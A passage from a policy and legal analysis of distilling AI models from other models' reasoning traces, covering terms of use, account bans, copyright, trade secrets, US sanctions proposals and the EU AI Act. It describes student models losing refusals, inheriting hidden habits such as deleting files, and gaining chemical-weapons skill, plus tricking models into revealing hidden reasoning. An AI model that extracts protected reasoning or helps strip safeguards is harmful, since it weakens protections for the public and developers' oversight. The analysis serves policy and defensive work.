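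Classifiers also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocks fewer than 0.1% of them, which could still mean up to 1,000 blocked requests a day for a business that sends a million. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, to make repeated attacks expensive. As a result, some innocent customers pay for responses they never receive. OpenAI's November document does not give a false alarm rate.

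### Traces that remain public

A distiller who can't get traces from closed models can still get them from open-weight ones, such as Kimi K3 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Altering these traces would hardly help, because antidistillation sampling works by changing how the teacher picks its tokens, and anyone who runs the model can switch it off.

Hiding traces therefore mainly protects the abilities that the best closed models have and the best open ones lack. Kimi K3 scored almost as high as Claude Fable 5 on the index that SCSP uses, so the gap in general ability can be small. The gap may be larger, and matter more, for a specific skill such as hacking, where a model that scores a few points higher could write an exploit that no open model can.

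Withholding traces does much less to protect the student's safeguards. A developer who switches from Claude's traces to an open model's may get a less capable student, but the training can still weaken the student's refusals, as training on R1's traces did with s1.1-7B.

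## Terms of use, licences and law

Developers that hide their models' traces also restrict how customers may use the text they can see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from training competing models on it, while most open-weight developers let anyone do so.

### What the terms and licences allow

OpenAI tightened its rules on 20 November 2026. Its *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers from using its models or their outputs to prepare training material for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. This covers written examples, scores, grading rubrics, practice tasks and the filtering of data from other sources. It applies even to people who do this work for someone else and never train a model themselves. A separate clause forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning, OpenAI's term for the hidden trace.

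A single line in the older, May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement bars customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. Customers may still fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid service, and they may train tools that sort or classify data as long as they don't distribute those tools.

The table compares these rules with other developers' terms. The Anthropic and Google API rows give the 2025 wording.

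| Terms | Training another model on outputs | Reasoning traces | Safety condition on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policies | Banned for substitutes, unless OpenAI approves | Extraction banned | None in the general rule; OpenAI considers safeguards when it grants exceptions |
| Anthropic commercial terms | Banned for competing models, unless Anthropic approves | Not named; reverse engineering banned | None |
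| Google Gemini API terms | Banned for competing models | Not named; reverse engineering banned | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 (MIT licence) | Allowed; DeepSeek mentions distillation explicitly | Same as other outputs | None |
| Qwen3 and GPT-OSS (Apache 2.0) | Allowed | Same as other outputs | None |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Allowed if a published student's name begins with "Llama" | Same as other outputs | None |
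| Gemma 3 terms | Allowed | Same as other outputs | Distributors must pass on Google's list of prohibited uses |

Google's terms for Gemma 3, an open-weight model, come closest to a safety condition. They treat a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma as a derivative of it, and anyone who distributes the derivative must bind users to Google's list of prohibited uses. But the list restricts only what people do with the student model, so a distributor could comply fully even if the student answers most harmful requests.

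Meta's naming rule is a simple provenance record. It doesn't seem to have much force, since the full names of DeepSeek's two Llama students begin with "DeepSeek-R1-Distill".

A developer who dislikes one model's terms can often train on another model's traces instead. The first version of s1 was trained on about 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini. The next version, s1.1, was trained on R1's traces for the same problems. R1's licence allows this.

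### Account bans

A closed developer can enforce its terms most quickly by closing the customer's account. OpenAI's agreement lets it suspend a customer who breaks the rules, without warning if necessary. But a ban can't recover text that the customer has already copied, and a determined customer can return under another name.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes resellers in China known as "transfer stations". They resell access to American models through purchased accounts and rented servers, many of them in Hong Kong and Singapore. One of the largest lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

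Anthropic and OpenAI also can't see everything that passes through their partners. Customers can reach Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, and Amazon promises not to share their inputs or outputs with the model's developer. Legitimate routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass each request to one of many models, can hide who the end user is. OpenRouter has a setting that restricts requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but the user has to turn it on.

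OpenAI's new policy partly addresses this problem by requiring services to get approval before reselling direct access to its models. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also shares clues about distillers' methods with other AI providers.

Even a successful ban may only move distillation to other companies' models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a November 2026 Reuters report that Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

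### Contract claims

A developer could also sue for breach of contract. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the distillation campaigns were contractual violations, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each judged that the campaigns broke its terms of service.

Developers have rarely tested such claims. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that users regularly broke these terms, and that no model developer had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or a court order. They doubt that courts would enforce the terms. The investment firm Variant published its analysis, *License to Distill*, after Anthropic's accusations, but still had to guess what Anthropic would plead.

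A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose a customer collects 10,000 answers from a closed model, in breach of its terms, and publishes them. Another developer then downloads the file and trains a student model on it. Only the customer has broken a contract, because the developer never agreed to the terms. Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, lists this requirement of a direct contractual relationship, known as privity, among the main obstacles to enforcement.

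OpenAI's November wording also covers people who supply outputs for training, including outputs left over from ordinary product use. That would apply to a customer who sells saved conversations, but it wouldn't bind the buyer. Variant suggests someone could collect such conversations with a browser plugin. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers buying other people's conversations harder to stop than direct collection.

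Copyright applies to everyone who copies a work, even if they never signed a contract, but it probably doesn't cover most model outputs because US law requires a human author. OpenAI also assigns any rights it has in the output to the customer, though it is less clear whether this includes hidden reasoning that OpenAI never meant to deliver. Copyright might not prevent distillation even if it covered the text. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that copyright protects expression, not ideas or methods, and a student model mostly learns methods.

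The lack of copyright can also weaken the contract claim. US federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, a doctrine called pre-emption. Courts have disagreed about how far it goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of a telephone directory's data, although the data had no copyright.
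- In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another appeals court upheld a contract that forbade reverse engineering.
- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a third appeals court rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that federal law pre-empted the claim.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a claim over posts scraped from X, partly for the same reason.

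None of these cases involved training a model on another model's output. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* relies on the first two to argue that someone who knowingly breaks an anti-distillation term loses the usual legal right to reverse engineer a product. PPC Land's *Legal experts warn AI terms of service may prove unenforceable in court* treats the Genius case as a sign that courts are becoming more sceptical. The San Francisco ruling may matter most for OpenAI, because California law governs its agreement outside Europe.

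Even a developer that won its case might recover little. OpenAI's agreement sends disputes to arbitration and generally limits damages to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The limit doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, so it probably wouldn't protect a company that ran thousands of fake accounts. But the developer could collect only if the company were somewhere a court could make it pay.

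### Trade secrets and computer fraud

A trade secret claim doesn't require a copyright, but the law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully. IIPLA's *Policy experts urge measured response to Chinese AI model distillation practices* concludes that a claim over mass distillation would probably fail. Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* gives the opposing argument that a developer who offers only controlled access to a model has chosen not to release what the model learned.

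That argument seems much stronger for hidden traces than for ordinary answers. OpenAI encrypts its models' reasoning and forbids customers to extract it, so a person who tricks a model into revealing it can't easily claim to have studied something that OpenAI sold them. No court has decided the question, though, and if a model reveals its reasoning easily, the defendant could argue that the developer hadn't protected the secret.

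Fraud law is more promising against the large campaigns. IIPLA notes that ordinary breaches of terms don't usually violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, but that using false identities or bypassing access controls might. CNAS says that using fraudulent credentials could be wire fraud.

In the closest real case, filed in December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. Customers had used this access to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, so enforcement can be hard even when the violation is clear.

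These legal theories all concern how the collector got the text, so even a court that accepted them all would have no reason to ask whether the student model refuses harmful requests.

### US government action

The US government has so far made accusations, issued advice and considered sanctions, but hasn't banned distillation.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Accuses mainly Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation; promises to share information with US companies and hold the entities accountable | Issued 23 April 2026 |
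| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Would identify companies that extract models' abilities and consider them for a trade blacklist | Passed a House committee unanimously on 22 April; not law by mid-November |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | Recommends defences to US companies | Published in September; not binding |
| Antitrust bill on AI security | Would protect legitimate cooperation between companies | Proposed as of August |
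| Emergency sanctions order | Would ban US companies from serving named distillers | Recommended by CNAS in June |

H.R. 8283 would use the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. Hansen (2026) writes in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that the Secretary of State would assess who was responsible for unauthorised extraction, and a government committee would then vote on whether to list them. On 15 November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

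Hansen expects that adding a company to the Entity List would make American AI companies refuse its traffic. CNAS is more doubtful, because the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat access to a model through an API as an export that needs a licence. A listed company might therefore lose access to chips but keep legal access to Claude or GPT. OpenAI's agreement bars anyone on the Entity List from its services, which partly closes this gap. But the Chinese companies already need false identities to get access, so another ban wouldn't change much for them.

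CNAS therefore recommends that the president declare a national emergency and use sanctions powers that cover services. The order would first freeze the assets of resellers and forbid American companies to provide AI services to the Chinese developers. Full sanctions on the developers would follow if they continued. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI supports a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign distillers, and wants stronger controls on chip exports.

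IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* points out that training on a huge collection of outputs takes a lot of computing power. Limited access to chips would therefore constrain a company building a frontier model, but not someone who wants a small student model. Martindale reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the US tries to constrain its AI models.

Companies also worry that sharing information about attackers could break the law. Competitors that agree on whom to ban may look like a cartel, and the Stored Communications Act limits what a provider can disclose about its customers. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share signals such as network addresses and account details, but not the contents of conversations. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill to ease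 the antitrust concern.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend such sharing, along with better detection of suspicious accounts. They make a riskier recommendation too, that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. It is also unknown how altered responses would affect the student model's safety.

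### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on some people who modify a model, but these would apply to few people who train a student on traces. Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The rules are lighter for most open-weight models. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and the duties then cover only the modification.

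Trace distillation normally uses far less than one third of the computing that went into training the original model. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's dataset had about 4.3 billion tokens, so three passes through it come to about 13 billion, or 0.07% of the Qwen2.5 total. Since each token takes about as much computing in fine-tuning as in original training, DeepSeek would have needed roughly 460 times as much text to reach one third.

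If the modifier can't find out how much computing the original took, the guidelines set a fixed threshold of a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or about $3.3\times10^{22}$. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For DeepSeek's largest student, with 70 billion parameters, this gives $6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.3\times10^{10})$, or about $5.5\times10^{21}$. That is a sixth of the threshold. Training s1.1-7B on its 1,000 traces would have taken thousands of times less still.

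The Act also requires providers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks. This duty could apply to a frontier model built partly from another company's traces, but it depends on the model's scale and abilities, regardless of how it learned them. The training summary is probably the Act's most relevant provision for distillation. In the Commission's template, providers state whether they made synthetic data, including through distillation, and which models on the market generated it. The summary therefore records where such data came from, though the small student models in most of the experiments would be exempt.

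### What the rules are for

OpenAI presents its ban as a safety measure. In its policy, it argues that capable models need safeguards that match their risks, and that training on outputs can pass on the abilities without the safeguards. IAPS adds that some of the resulting models could have military uses, and argues that companies can't deal with the problem without government help. Hansen makes a different safety argument, that a wider lead over China would give American companies time to slow down and test their models, though this depends on the companies using the time that way.

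Critics see the bans mainly as protection from competition. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) points out that on 1 September the Justice Department told a court that training on copyrighted text is fair use. About a week later, the security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) objects more generally that AI companies are settling questions of public policy for themselves in fine print.

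Distillation is also common among American developers. *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, a newsletter by a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, reports that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, that the institute's own Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed models, and that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, would take no action against Chinese distillers and has suggested an "American distillation regime", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026).

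The wording of OpenAI's rule gives the critics some support. It forbids customers to train a rival model, even one that reliably refuses harmful requests, but it doesn't cover a dangerous model that doesn't compete with OpenAI. A rule written only for safety would presumably mention how the student model behaves. But OpenAI doesn't ignore dangerous models, since other parts of its policy forbid weapons development and hacking. A commercial motive also doesn't make the safety concern false, because the same ban can protect both revenue and the public.

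The wording may also affect whether courts enforce the clause. Henderson and Lemley think terms against competition will probably be even harder to enforce than terms against harmful use. OpenAI's new safety explanation might help the company defend the clause, but a judge could still look at what the clause forbids.

Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions. This is reasonable, but CNAS estimates that measuring it by training a frontier model with and without distilled data would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and argues that governments can't wait for complete information.

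A third approach would allow distillation if the developer added safety examples, recorded which models had written its data and tested the student before release. OpenAI already considers a partner's safeguards when it grants exceptions. Researchers have recommended both safety data and tests of the student, but no licence in the table requires all three conditions.

### Whether the rules would have prevented the harm

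To compare these approaches, the table gives my assessment of what each would have done about four of the problems researchers found in their experiments.

| Problem | Ban on distilling closed models | Required safety examples | Provenance record | Required test of the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals lost after training on R1's maths and science traces | No effect, because R1's licence allows it | Would prevent most of it for plain requests | Would help find the cause | Would detect it |
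| Refusals lost after reinforcement learning without a teacher | No effect | Might help | No effect | Would detect it |
| Hidden habit from a closely related teacher | Little effect, because companies can distil their own models | Untested | Would warn that the models are related | Would detect it only with suitable tasks |
| Chemical weapons skill from harmless answers | Would help only if enforced | No effect on someone who leaves them out | No effect on someone who keeps no record | No effect on someone who never submits the model |

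Bans on training on a model's traces are least effective against the most common problem, weakened refusals. The best evidence for this problem comes from models trained on traces from R1, whose weights are open. Even if every closed developer had banned such training and enforced the ban perfectly, those experiments and the released models like them would have been the same.

A ban could also prevent developers from repairing a model's safety. STAR-1 used GPT-4o to choose its safety traces. OpenAI's November policy forbids using its models to select training data for a model that counts as a substitute, so a developer who repeated this for such a model would break the policy. The developer could use an open-weight grader instead, or ask for an exception, but the policy makes no general allowance for training that improves safety.

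Bans make more sense when a student model could learn dangerous abilities. An open model worse at chemistry than Claude couldn't have taught Kaunismaa and colleagues' student as much as Claude did. Closing accounts and checking customers' identities could make collecting a model's outputs slower and more expensive. A written ban alone adds little, because someone planning an attack won't obey it.

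A condition requiring developers to add safety examples when they train on reasoning traces would help a well-meaning developer who doesn't realise that maths traces can weaken refusals. Yong and Bach needed only 50 safety examples to restore most of s1.1-7B's refusals, so complying would take little work. But someone who wants a model that never refuses can ignore the condition.

A safety condition is better applied to the trained student than to the dataset. SafeChain would have passed a rule that every training example must clear a safety filter, yet it made Qwen3-8B less safe. The plans that taught an agent to delete files would probably have passed too.

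Testing the student requires the same care. A list of harmful requests would not reveal the agent's habit, for example. A reasonable minimum would be to test both the starting model and the student on plain requests, jailbreaks, ambiguous tasks and prompts in the style of the training data. A small research group could probably do this for a maths model, but testing agents would require simulated tools and many repeated runs.

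Provenance records would make the other measures work better, though they prevent nothing directly. A developer who knew that the teacher and student came from the same model could look harder for hidden habits. Researchers would also be less likely to misclassify the models they compare. Records have to cover the whole chain of models and datasets, because a student can learn from R1 through a dataset and two intermediate models.

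Safety conditions on a public dataset would face the same legal problem as bans. If nobody owns the copyright in a collection of traces, its publisher can attach conditions but may be unable to enforce them against someone who gets a copy elsewhere. Websites that host models could instead ask for a provenance record and test results before they list a new student, and companies could ask for the same before they build a product on one. Neither would need to prove who owned the traces. These checks would not cover students that their makers share privately.
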